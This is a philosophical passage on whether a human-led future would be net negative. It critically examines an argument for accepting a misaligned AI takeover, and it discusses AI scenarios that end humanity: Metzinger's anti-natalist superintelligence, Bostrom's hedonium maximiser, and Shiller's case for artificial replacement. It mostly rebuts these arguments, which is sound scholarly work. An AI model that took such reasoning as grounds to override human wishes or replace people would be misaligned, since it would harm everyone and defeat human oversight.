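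A pessimist about wild nature also has a reason to want people around, at least on Earth, because people destroy habitats and so reduce the number of wild animals. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, reports an estimate that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years of life every year. The estimate assumes that humans have cut insect numbers by a tenth, and the paper stresses its uncertainty. If insects' lives are bad, this counts against human extinction, which would let insect numbers recover. The pessimist's case therefore depends mainly on what people would do away from Earth.

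### What might spread through space

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised in 2019), Brian Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering.

Tomasik describes several ways in which colonising space could multiply suffering. People might terraform dead planets so that they support life, or send out capsules of microbes to seed life across the galaxy, and the resulting animals would live and die as wild animals do on Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution on thousands of kinds of planet, in enough detail that the simulated animals could feel. An advanced AI might rely on huge numbers of small learning programs that work enough like the pain mechanisms in our brains to suffer, which Tomasik calls suffering subroutines. He also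 expects that the largest source of suffering could easily be something nobody has thought of.

Of these, terraforming may matter least. Tomasik notes that it would take thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most, and digital minds don't need breathable air. If digital minds can suffer, they resemble farmed animals because they are useful to people and have no power over them. They may be even harder to sympathise with, since they needn't have faces or voices. Pilz and colleagues add that people might create them for fun. Violent video games, for example, would cause suffering if their characters could feel.

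Colonisation could also relieve suffering, if humans found planets full of miserable wild animals and helped them. Tomasik is doubtful, because we haven't found any such planets, the creatures on them might not feel anything, and environmentalists would probably want us to leave them alone. He also argues that life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds than evolution ever produced. Unless suffering were extremely rare among those minds, they would add more of it than humans could remove by helping wild animals, even if every planet had animals that needed help.

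However, the 70% refers only to suffering. Suppose that the people of the world from the previous section, with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, settle a million planets just like it. Suffering would rise to about 10 million units and happiness to about 90 million. Colonisation would have increased suffering, but someone who weighs the two equally would think the result very good. Tomasik acknowledges in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. His figure is therefore not a 70% probability that a human-led future would be net-negative, except for people who count only suffering. He also reached it by personal judgement, without a model.

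A pessimist who gives suffering and happiness equal weight can reach a bleak verdict only by making the stronger claim that suffering would outgrow happiness. The evidence from animals gives this some support, since a civilisation can be pleasant for its rulers and dreadful for the far larger number of beings they use. But that support depends on whether future people would remain as careless as people are now.

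### What future people will want

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the classic statement of the optimistic view, Nick Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Few pessimists would deny this, but they doubt that people would use the technology that way. Tomasik thinks that if humans discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would want to use it to run more minds, a significant fraction of which might suffer terribly.

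To move from what could happen to what would happen, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask how the aims of future agents might relate to the aims we would have after long and careful reflection. Future agents might want the same things as us, care about things that don't matter to us, or value exactly what we think is bad. They consider the last possibility very unlikely. An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't particularly dislike flourishing lives, just as we don't particularly dislike paperclips. An agent's goals can be unrelated to ours in countless ways, but can be the reverse of ours in only a few. Some people are sadistic or vengeful, but far more would prefer others to be happy, other things being equal, and most societies have laws against hurting people.

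Agents who care about welfare would use some of their resources to create happy minds. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only part of that goes into conscious experience, so minds designed for happiness might produce far more of it per unit of energy than humans do. Indifferent agents would affect welfare only by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the good futures to be further above zero than the bad ones are below it, which would make the average positive even if good futures were not in the majority.

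Their optimism is meant for people who value happiness as well as the absence of suffering. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, such a person values a future run by good agents at +100 and one run by indifferent agents at −5. If the two are equally likely, the average is +47.5. Someone focused on suffering values the same futures at −10 and −100, for an average of −55.

The −5 is the least well-supported number in the example. Nearly all the harm that people do to animals is a side effect of wanting something else, and so was much of the harm that slave owners did. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, and they accept that useful digital minds might greatly outnumber the agents who own them. They reply that evolution made pain so intense for reasons that don't apply to a designed mind, and that it would probably be possible to avoid most suffering while keeping most of the productivity,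 so even a little concern would prevent a lot of suffering. That may be right, but many people already have a little concern for pigs, and it hasn't prevented much of their suffering. If indifferent agents ran a future full of suffering workers worth −200, the average for the first person would be −50.

Pilz and colleagues support this point with other ways a future could go badly without anyone intending to cause misery. For example, a state that won a race to build advanced AI might keep power indefinitely, and any group of beings whose interests it overlooked would then be neglected for as long as it ruled. Unlike Brauner and Grosse-Holz, they also doubt that people would do much good for creatures elsewhere in the universe.

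Brauner and Grosse-Holz put rough numbers on that hope, which might give even a suffering-focused person a reason to want humanity to survive. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains a great deal we would, on reflection, want to improve, and that altruists would then spend 25% of their resources on relieving it, for an expected 20% × 25% = 5% of altruistic resources. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones, so the resources spent on deliberately creating suffering would equal only about 2.5% of altruistic resources. On these figures, humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused.

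They describe these as wild guesses and the result as an upper bound. If the ratio were 20 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, the two amounts would be equal, and at lower ratios humanity would do more harm than good. The sum also leaves out accidental suffering, which is Tomasik's main worry, on the assumption that side effects would cancel out.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz see only a little value in leaving the decision about settling space to our descendants, who might be wiser and could choose not to settle it if it looked like a mistake. Descendants who would stop for moral reasons would have colonised space fairly humanely anyway, and callous ones wouldn't stop.

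### If the universe would not stay empty

If humans died out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle the region of space that we would have settled, so the alternative to a human-led future may not be an empty one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a civilisation to share fewer of our values. They conclude that pessimists should think better of human survival than they otherwise would, because the alternative could be even worse.

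Tomasik did the sum with invented values. Suppose colonisation by aliens is worth −1 and colonisation by humans who keep their values is worth −0.5. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that humans will lose control of the process to forces no kinder than the aliens. Colonisation from Earth is then worth

0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75.

If Earth doesn't colonise space, the expected value is −1 multiplied by the probability that aliens do so instead. Colonisation from Earth is therefore better only if that probability is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident because we have never seen any sign of aliens. On his figures, the possibility of aliens makes a human-led future less bad by comparison, but still worse than Earth not colonising space.

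### The value of the future and the value of protecting it

Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim that *efforts to reduce* extinction risk have positive expected value, which could be true even if a human-led future were net-negative. Work to prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war also makes smaller disasters less likely. Civilisation would probably recover from these, but possibly with crueller values, or with rival states racing to build dangerous technology. The work also tends to encourage international cooperation. A pessimist could welcome both effects while regretting that the work makes survival more likely.

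Aaron Bergman, who co-wrote the reply, held almost exactly this combination of views. He gave a 30% chance that it would be good to press a button that only reduced extinction risk, but a 75% chance that the work people actually do to reduce that risk is good overall. Most of the difference came from AI safety work, which he thought also reduces the risk of vast suffering. Before doing most of their research, the five members of his team agreed to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and several still thought at the end that reducing extinction risk was probably good.

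### Matter made for pleasure or for pain

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) argues for optimism by imagining computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium. He calls the equivalent for pain dolorium. If a civilisation used a significant share of a galaxy's energy for either, it would create so much feeling that all human and animal lives would hardly affect the total, so his argument doesn't depend on how future people treat animals or workers.

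The value of the future would then depend on how much hedonium and dolorium there was, and on how much pleasure or pain each produced per unit of energy. Shulman assumes by default that the two are equally efficient. If so, the future is good if people make more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks "even quite weak benevolence" could be enough for that. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its energy on hedonium because a few of its members like the idea, and 0.1% on dolorium because a few others are cruel. It would produce ten times as much pleasure as pain, even though 98.9% of its energy went to neither.

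Shulman uses evolution to explain why the worst pains we know of seem far more intense than the best pleasures, a difference that may make equal efficiency seem implausible. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating gains it comparatively little, so natural selection made the injury hurt more than the mating pleases. Someone who designed a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as intense as they liked.

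In the comments under Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states of mind might also be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman answered that pain accompanies damage in animals because evolution linked the two, and that an artificial mind needn't have the same link.

In a 2017 reply, Knutsson objects that comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain may be meaningless. To say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we would need to know what a unit of each is and how the units compare, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that somebody can notice, but it is hard to say what this would mean for hardware, and a machine that registered many tiny differences might not be suffering very badly. He adds that even if hedonium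 and dolorium ran equally efficiently, dolorium might be cheaper or easier to build.

Magnus Vinding goes further in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* by appealing to the view that happiness is only the absence of craving or need. On that view, no amount of hedonium would have any value.

Vinding's reply will persuade only people who already accept that view of happiness. Knutsson's is more general, but if pleasure and pain have no common unit, a bleak forecast that weights them equally makes no more sense than an optimistic one. His reply does remove the presumption that pleasure and pain are equally easy to produce. If the same resources could produce more than ten times as much pain as pleasure, the civilisation that devoted ten times as many resources to hedonium as to producing pain would still contain more pain than pleasure.

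Shulman's argument also assumes that somebody will want to make hedonium. One commenter on his post pointed out that competition favours groups that put their resources into growth, and that these groups would make neither hedonium nor dolorium. If a powerful group did care about creating pleasure, its rivals could extort concessions by threatening to create pain. Futures with a lot of hedonium might then tend to contain a lot of dolorium too, and a weak bias towards kindness would give less protection than Shulman suggests.

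### How rare extremes decide the sign

If Shulman is right about the scale of these extremes, most of the evidence about ordinary futures hardly affects the answer. Suppose there is a 98% chance of an ordinary future worth +1, a 1% chance of a wonderful one worth +1,000, and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000. The expected value is

0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 0.98 + 10 − 10 = +0.98.

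Now lower the chance of the wonderful future to 0.9% and raise the chance of the terrible one to 1.1%:

0.98 × 1 + 0.009 × 1,000 + 0.011 × (−1,000) = 0.98 + 9 − 11 = −1.02.

Changing two probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point each was enough to make the future no longer worth having, and nobody can forecast even the next decade that precisely. Showing that ordinary futures are better than we thought would barely help, since doubling their value to +2 would only bring the total to −0.04.

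Giving suffering slightly more weight than happiness has almost the same effect. If the probabilities stay at their original values and each unit of suffering counts 1.1 times as much as a unit of happiness, the terrible future contributes −11 instead of −10, and the total is −0.02.

Despite this sensitivity, some guesses are better than others. In *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, one author accepts that the extremes decide the matter and takes this as grounds for optimism, because an AI that deliberately maximises something good seems much more likely than one that deliberately maximises something bad. If the wonderful future had a 1.5% chance and the terrible one 0.5%, the total would be +10.98. Optimists therefore have to defend the ratio between these two probabilities, while pessimists have to explain how such an extremely bad outcome could come about when almost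 nobody would want it.

### *Better Futures* and the debate since 2025

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays released in August 2025, addresses a different question from the pessimists', though it is easy to misread as an answer to them. Its main writer is William MacAskill, who wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains that people can improve the long-run future either by avoiding outcomes worth roughly nothing, such as extinction or takeover by a misaligned AI, or by improving the futures in which we survive. He thinks altruists have concentrated too much on the first. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he writes that a future in which we survive would probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

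To illustrate his case, MacAskill uses a 20% risk of a future worth nearly nothing. If the best achievable future has a value of 1 and the other 80% of futures average a tenth of that, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the risk would raise it to 0.1, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8.

These quantities come from comparing gambles. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set the value of near-term extinction at zero. They count the best future as more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. They also suggest a model in which a future's value is the product of many factors, each between zero and one, so a low score on any factor makes the whole product low. If ten factors each score one half, the future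 has less than a thousandth of the maximum value.

The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to represent the future's value as a product of positive numbers, because such a product can never be negative and it is easy to imagine futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse responds to the general complaint in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where he says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely or not worth attention.

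So the series doesn't show that a human-led future would be good on balance, and one of its claims may even support the pessimists' case. If most surviving futures are only slightly better than extinction, fewer terrible ones are needed to bring the average below zero. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. If 95% of surviving futures are worth 0.05 on average and the other 5% are worth −1, the expected value is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.0025.

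The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on a similar choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users considered whether, with the next unit of effort, it is "better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on increasing the value of the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) explained in the introductory post, *Announcing*, that users would mark their position on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add their reasons.

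Voters' reasons are more informative than their positions on the scale, because they interpreted the statement differently. A footnote adopted the wide definition of extinction, which counts a civilisation of AIs as survival. *Existential Choices Debate Week* includes a warning that this definition would put most AI safety work on the other side of the question, and at least one voter ignored the footnote for this reason. Many also voted based on what they thought people could achieve. Several agreed with the statement because they knew of no reliable way to improve the distant future, whatever its value.

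Voters in the *Discussion Thread* nevertheless disagreed about whether the future would be good or bad overall. One wrote that the far future looks negative on average on its current path, and that reducing extinction risk therefore only multiplies the harm. Another thought the future could be really bad if we treat digital minds the way we treat livestock. A third thought it probably positive but not robustly so, since the main argument for optimism is theoretical and the historical record is ambiguous. This third view seems to describe the evidence fairly, because the best arguments for optimism concern what powerful and reflective agents would choose to do, and the best evidence for pessimism is what people have done so far.

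A year later, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) proposed a statement for the Forum's debate week of 23 to 29 March 2026: a world in which AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. The forecasts largely depend on these other beings.

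## The argument for accepting a misaligned AI, premise by premise

Someone who expects a human-led future to go badly might reason like this:

1. A human-led future, H, is worse than an empty one.
2. A future run by a misaligned AI, M, is better than H.
3. We may accept whichever outcome is better.

So we may accept M.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't depend on premise 1. If M is better than H, and we may accept the better outcome, then we may accept M even if H would be wonderful. Pessimism about H serves to make premise 2 believable. The unstated reasoning is that H is worth less than zero, so an AI that kills everyone would improve matters by raising the value to zero. This treats M as if it were E, the empty future.

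The moral views and forecasts already described give a pessimist serious grounds for premise 1. Premise 3 moves from how good an outcome is to what we are permitted to do, and "accept" could mean anything from not campaigning against a dangerous AI to helping build one. Many people who agreed that M was better than H would still reject that step. But the argument has a serious problem before that, at premise 2.

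### Why an AI's world might not be empty

Tomasik doubts that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would spread through the galaxy without adding suffering of its own. Pessimists might hope it would add none while wiping out any suffering wildlife it met, and Tomasik has good reason to share that hope, since he gives priority to reducing suffering. But a generally intelligent AI would have reason to do science, which might include experiments on creatures that can feel. It would also need many intelligent robots to run its mines, power plants and factories, and scientists and engineers to design them, and some of these might be able to suffer.

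A stupid paperclip machine might do none of this, but Tomasik finds it hard to see how a stupid machine could cause human extinction. This is a problem for premise 2, because an AI would need broad abilities to defeat eight billion people who don't want to die, and the same abilities would let it do research and run an enormous economy once they were gone.

Knutsson similarly argues that AI is one of the more feasible causes of complete extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But AI is also the cause most likely to fill space with far more sentient beings than Earth has ever had. He concludes that even a strict negative utilitarian would probably not find it best to end humanity with AI.

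A vast civilisation might still contain no sentient beings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik considers the possibility that paperclip factories would be monotonous. Setting them up on many planets would take adaptable minds, but running them might take only simple machines following fixed routines, with no hunger, no predators and few accidents. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness, because people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks and very little would be unfamiliar to a mind that had mastered everything. Tomasik has some sympathy with this, but he expects the AI to keep some intelligent supervisors and to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to research and planning, which alone could support far more minds than are alive today.

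### The break-even sum

Let H be worth −1. Suppose that the AI leaves nothing that can feel with probability q, and that otherwise it spreads and creates a civilisation worth −h. The expected value of M is then

M = q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−h) = −(1 − q)h.

M is better than H if (1 − q)h is less than 1, which means that h must be less than 1/(1 − q).

With q = 0.5, the break-even value of h is 2. M is worth −0.75 if h is 1.5, which is better than H, and −1.5 if h is 3, which is worse. The pessimist's opinion of H is the same in both cases, and E would be better than H in both, so we can't tell from premise 1 which case we are in.

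A higher chance of emptiness makes room for a worse civilisation. At q = 0.2 the break-even value of h is 1.25, at q = 0.8 it is 5, and at q = 0.9 it is 10. A pessimist who feels 90% sure that the machines would feel nothing might think that settles it. But h is an average, and a small chance of something extreme can dominate an average. Suppose that 99% of the civilisations an AI might create are only half as bad as H, at −0.5, while 1% are worth −1,000. Then

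h = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.495.

Even with q = 0.9, M is worth about −1.05, slightly worse than H at −1. Human-led futures could also include extremes, and the −1 has to average over them. The comparison therefore depends on whether extremes are more likely, or more extreme, under the AI.

Tomasik put made-up numbers on this comparison, counting only suffering. A typical rogue AI scored −210 and an AI that carries on human values scored −228.2. If we rescale so that H is −1, M is about −0.92, and premise 2 is just about true. The human total includes −100 for worlds that people might simulate because they like them, some of which would contain horrors, and −15 for sadists who get computing power. The rogue AI scores worse on scientific experiments, at −80 compared with −60, because it would have less empathy for its subjects.

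The result is too uncertain to carry any weight. The human total also includes +50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody can imagine yet. If Tomasik had written +70, the total would have been −208.2 and premise 2 would have been false. He says the estimates have huge error bars, and later in the same essay he writes that a first guess may favour the AI with human values, which is the opposite of what his figures show.

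The list is more useful for showing which kinds of pessimism support premise 2. Someone whose bleak view rests on specifically human failings, such as cruelty or a taste for violent entertainment, has some reason to prefer an AI that lacks them. But the most common grounds for pessimism are that powerful agents neglect powerless beings who are useful to them, and that space would let them do so on an enormous scale. These concerns apply at least as much to an AI civilisation as to a human one. Tomasik expects most AIs to have less empathy than people, partly because human empathy comes in part from a history of raising children, which AIs would lack. If we raise our estimate of how badly H would go for these reasons, we should usually raise h too.

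### Weapons and asteroids that leave nothing behind

Philosophers argued about whether a bleak view justifies destruction long before anyone applied the question to AI. Most of their examples involve destruction that leaves no suffering behind, so they are poor guides to an AI takeover.

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this obviously wicked. Someone who argues for accepting a misaligned AI makes the same inference but keeps the moral theory and accepts the conclusion.

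Karl Popper, whose remarks Smart was criticising, had put two other principles alongside the reduction of suffering, one in favour of tolerance and one against tyranny. Smart anticipated the objection that a "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant. He replied that even benevolent tyranny is objectionable because it leads to misery in the long run, whereas the explosion would leave nobody to suffer later. His brother J. J. C. Smart argued in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader would not treat Popper as a negative utilitarian of this kind. Others have tried to repair the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises it to rest on needs, so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

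Whether or not Smart's reply to Popper succeeds, it doesn't carry over to AI, because a takeover would be followed by a very long period under a ruler that nobody could remove. The ordinary case against tyranny therefore applies in full, even for someone who cares only about suffering.

Roger Crisp, in *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, replaces the weapon with an asteroid that you could deflect. His longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, specifies that the asteroid would kill every sentient creature and release gases that prevent sentient life from evolving again. That outcome does amount to E, at least on Earth.

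Crisp asks you to choose between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by as much pleasure and other good things as you like. He thinks it's not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for the hour, and so to choose extinction. Since the future will contain vastly more than an hour of torture, letting the asteroid hit might be the best outcome. He claims only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, and that philosophers should study the question much more.

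Many people will say they would accept the hour. Crisp replies that most of them don't know what they would be agreeing to. Torture survivors report that they can't convey how bad it was, and even people who have felt extreme pain may be unable to recall it. The Victorian writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found that between attacks she could remember that she had been in pain but not what it was like. This is a good reason to distrust people who confidently accept the hour, but it also makes a confident refusal harder to defend, since someone who has never been tortured has no better basis for saying that nothing could compensate for it.

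Crisp himself raises a further objection. Suppose the hour of torture is split into 3,600 separate seconds scattered across an immensely long and happy life. Choosing death to avoid an occasional dreadful second seems like a mistake. Crisp replies that we may be judging each second by itself instead of adding them together, and that nobody can grasp how bad terror and dread are by imagining one second of them. That may be so, but a single second with no dread before it and no despair after it might also lack much of what makes torture terrible, in which case the scattered seconds would be less bad in total than the original hour.

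Crisp's view gives little basis for judging M, which matters for the AI argument. *Pessimism about the Future* notes in a footnote that a pessimist of this kind can avoid many practical questions about probabilities. That is true of the asteroid, because one of the two outcomes contains no torture. But H and M may well both contain more than an hour of it. If so, no quantity of good things could redeem either one, and the pessimist has to ask how much extreme suffering each is likely to contain. Crisp's hour of torture therefore gives premise 1 very strong support but neither supports nor weakens premise 2.

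### Killing in order to replace

The philosophers who use Smart's objection often prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that this theory faces an objection at least as bad. Dale Jamieson described it in 1984 as the Replacement Argument, on which a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. In one of Knutsson's versions, the replacements could be sentient machines, and they need only make total happiness slightly higher.

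Suppose that the human-led future would contain 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that killing everyone would lead to a future of machines with 900 units of happiness and 200 of suffering. An ordinary utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, has to favour the killing because it raises the total from 80 to 700. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, has to oppose it because it raises suffering from 10 to 200.

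This resembles an AI takeover much more closely than Smart's weapon does, because something comes after the killing. It shows that a person can conclude that we should accept M without being pessimistic about humanity, just by thinking that the machines would be happier or more numerous. It also shows that people with the bleakest values may have the strongest reason to resist, if the machines would add more suffering than they removed.

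Knutsson thinks the ordinary utilitarian's killing is the more objectionable of the two. We are used to killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack a crowd. Killing people to create additional happiness seems to have no such precedent. He has a point about motives, but his examples differ from the ruler's case in other ways. The vet acts for the animal's own sake, and the officer shoots the attacker, whereas Smart's ruler kills billions of people who want to live and have attacked nobody. Knutsson aims only to show that ordinary utilitarians are no better placed than negative ones. If he succeeds, both theories have trouble with premise 3, so his argument doesn't support that premise.

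Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which an AI with perfect morals kills everyone. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) draws attention to the passage. If there are objective moral truths and they tell us to maximise pleasure, a superintelligent AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. It would kill us all because human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. On these assumptions, the result would be the best possible future. But this AI makes hedonium because it aims at pleasure, and an AI whose goals were a training accident would make it only by an extraordinary coincidence.

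### An AI that concludes we would be better off not existing

Thomas Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) describes a superintelligence that shares the pessimist's view. It surpasses us in every field, including moral reasoning, and respects the values we have given it, one of which is to make all sentient beings as happy as possible. It discovers that the lives of creatures on Earth contain far more suffering and frustration than the creatures can notice, and that they almost never reach even a neutral balance. It also sees that people feel it is more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier, and infers that we value minimising suffering more highly than we had realised. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the AI concludes that it would be best for future conscious beings on this planet never to exist.

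In Metzinger's story, people can't see this for themselves because they have an "existence bias". Evolution has made us willing to do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is good for us.

Unlike the agent that ignored the coin, this AI has the goal its makers intended, so it is not misaligned in the usual sense. Metzinger writes that the scenario involves no alignment problem. The AI disagrees with us about the facts, and about what our own values imply once we know the facts. Similarly, a financial adviser who tells you to sell your house may be giving unwelcome advice while still sharing your aim of a comfortable retirement.

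It would also behave very differently. Metzinger is describing anti-natalism, the opposition to creating people that Benatar also defends, and notes that anti-natalists generally want humanity to end peacefully. He adds that a fully rational superintelligence would be willing to end its own existence if it saw good reason to. Such an AI could help humanity die out peacefully and then switch itself off, leaving something close to E. A misaligned AI with a project to complete would have a reason to protect itself and keep running.

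Metzinger doesn't offer the story as a prediction or give it a probability. He also concedes that its factual premise, about how much suffering lives contain, might be false, or that we might make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology, perhaps with the AI's help, could make human lives clearly worth living. But he adds that even if every human being became a "vegan Buddha", wild animals would still be suffering. His own practical advice concerns the danger of M. For years he has called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because we might recklessly multiply suffering, for example through cascades of virtual copies that experience their own existence as something bad.

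Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that the AI's conclusion would be a discovery. There is probably no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its makers would have to decide what they meant by "ethics". If they built it to infer our values from our choices, it would treat our wish to go on living as one of those values and could never dismiss it as a bias. If they built it to work out what we would want if we were wiser and better informed, it might call the wish a bias, but there are many ways to work this out, and they could give different answers. The AI's bleak conclusion would then depend on a choice its makers made when setting it up.

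Gloor asks whether we would let such an AI reach Metzinger's conclusion or rule that conclusion out in advance. He suggests that we might accept it if the AI could persuade us by honest argument that it followed from what we care about on reflection. Metzinger instead expects that humanity would immediately declare war on the AI. The AI is clearly aligned only while it advises and persuades. If it went ahead against nearly everyone's wishes, its alignment would be doubtful, because on the broad definition an AI is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of society at large.

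A pessimist who finds Metzinger's story convincing therefore has a reason to want aligned AI. An aligned superintelligence, unlike a misaligned one, would have a reason to check whether the pessimism is justified. If it were, the AI could look for the gentlest response, which might be to make lives better instead of ending them.

### Animals left behind

Smart's weapon destroys the human race, but by the end of his article he calls the person who uses it a world-exploder and a possible saviour of the animals too. Killing all humans is different from killing all sentient life. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals and nobody left who might one day help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again, perhaps followed by another species capable of space travel. Crisp includes poisonous gases in his scenario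 to rule this out.

No gases come with a misaligned AI, so the branch of the break-even sum in which it "leaves nothing" is harder to reach than it looks. If the AI killed humanity and then broke down, the animals would remain. If it took the planet apart for raw materials, the animals would die, but an AI able to do that would very likely go on to other planets. To produce E, it would have to eliminate all sentient life and then either stop or expand without ever creating a mind that could feel. Suppose q is 0.5 and h is 1.5, as before, but that the first branch leaves behind wild animals whose lives are worth −0.6 in total. M is then worth

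0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −1.05,

and it loses to H. If wild animals' lives are good on balance, the correction goes the other way.

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a forum post that collects such arguments, shows how easily people overlook what comes after extinction. One argument it lists is that humanity should die out now, because advanced AI and related technologies might otherwise create astronomical suffering. That would be a reason to prefer a future without such AI, but it makes no sense as a reason to accept extinction caused by one. Another argument is that humanity should die out to protect nature. A commenter objects that this conflicts with the arguments about preventing suffering, since anyone who thinks it bad to create beings that suffer should also worry about animals being born.

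### Aliens who might come instead

If no one from Earth colonised our part of the universe, aliens might. Tomasik's calculation uses invented values of −0.5 for colonisation guided by human values and −1 for any other kind. With those values, colonisation from Earth is better than leaving space open only if the chance that aliens would colonise it is above 75%.

That threshold depends on his assumption that humans have a 50% chance of losing control of the process, to a rogue AI or to competition among ruthless groups. Let Q stand for that chance, and P for the chance that aliens come when we don't. Leaving space open is then worth −P, and colonisation from Earth is worth

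−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) = −(0.5 + 0.5Q),

so it is better only if P is above 0.5 + 0.5Q. If humans were certain to keep control, the threshold would be 0.5. Tomasik suspects that Q is higher than the 0.5 he used, given how often one dominant power on Earth has overthrown another. With Q = 0.8, the threshold would be 0.9.

He then drops the assumption that a rogue AI would be exactly as bad as the aliens. Let its value be r, and suppose that the aliens are as likely as we are to lose control to an AI of their own. With Q = 0.5, colonisation from Earth is better only if

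P > (r − 0.5)/(r − 1).

The threshold is 0.5 if rogue AIs cause no suffering (r = 0), 0.75 again if r is −1, and 0.875 if r is −3. Our greater kindness matters less the worse rogue AIs are, because both civilisations run the same risk of losing control.

Each input is open to challenge. Tomasik thinks it plausible that humans are kinder than the average civilisation, partly because we seem kinder than most animals and partly because people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. The second reason should make us discount our opinion of ourselves. He also points out that human colonisation might be worse than alien colonisation, because minds that humans created would tend to resemble ours and so would be more likely to suffer in ways we recognise. The value of P is very uncertain. Tomasik doubts that it is above 0.75, though he mentions an argument that the chance is quite high. The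 calculation also treats every kind of colonisation as at best harmless, which only someone with a bleak view would accept, and it leaves out the danger of conflict if several civilisations competed for the same territory.

The calculation addresses whether Earth should colonise space at all, while premise 2 concerns who should be in charge if it does. But Tomasik's opening figures are relevant to premise 2, because they imply that colonisation by a rogue AI would be twice as bad as colonisation guided by human values. On those figures, M can be better than H only because of the chance that the AI never spreads or never creates anything that feels.

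If the AI never spreads, aliens might. We can add them to the break-even sum by rescaling Tomasik's numbers so that H is −1 and alien colonisation is −2. Take q = 0.5 and h = 1.5, the case in which M came out ahead at −0.75, and suppose that when the AI leaves nothing behind it also leaves space open. The value of M becomes

0.5 × (−2P) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −P − 0.75.

M now loses to H whenever the chance of aliens is above 25%.

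## Whether AI successors could make replacement acceptable

The break-even calculation assumed that an AI's world would be worth zero or less, which may be too pessimistic. If AI successors lived better than people ever have, M could be worth far more than an empty future, and premise 2 could hold even for someone who expects humanity to do fairly well.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring the human race to an end so that they can have our resources. One of his two starting assumptions is that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He argues briefly that engineers keep getting better at imitating what neurons do, so they could probably build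 creatures that act as we do. When an animal behaves like us because similar processes are going on in its head, we take it to have similar experiences, and he thinks we should treat machines the same way.

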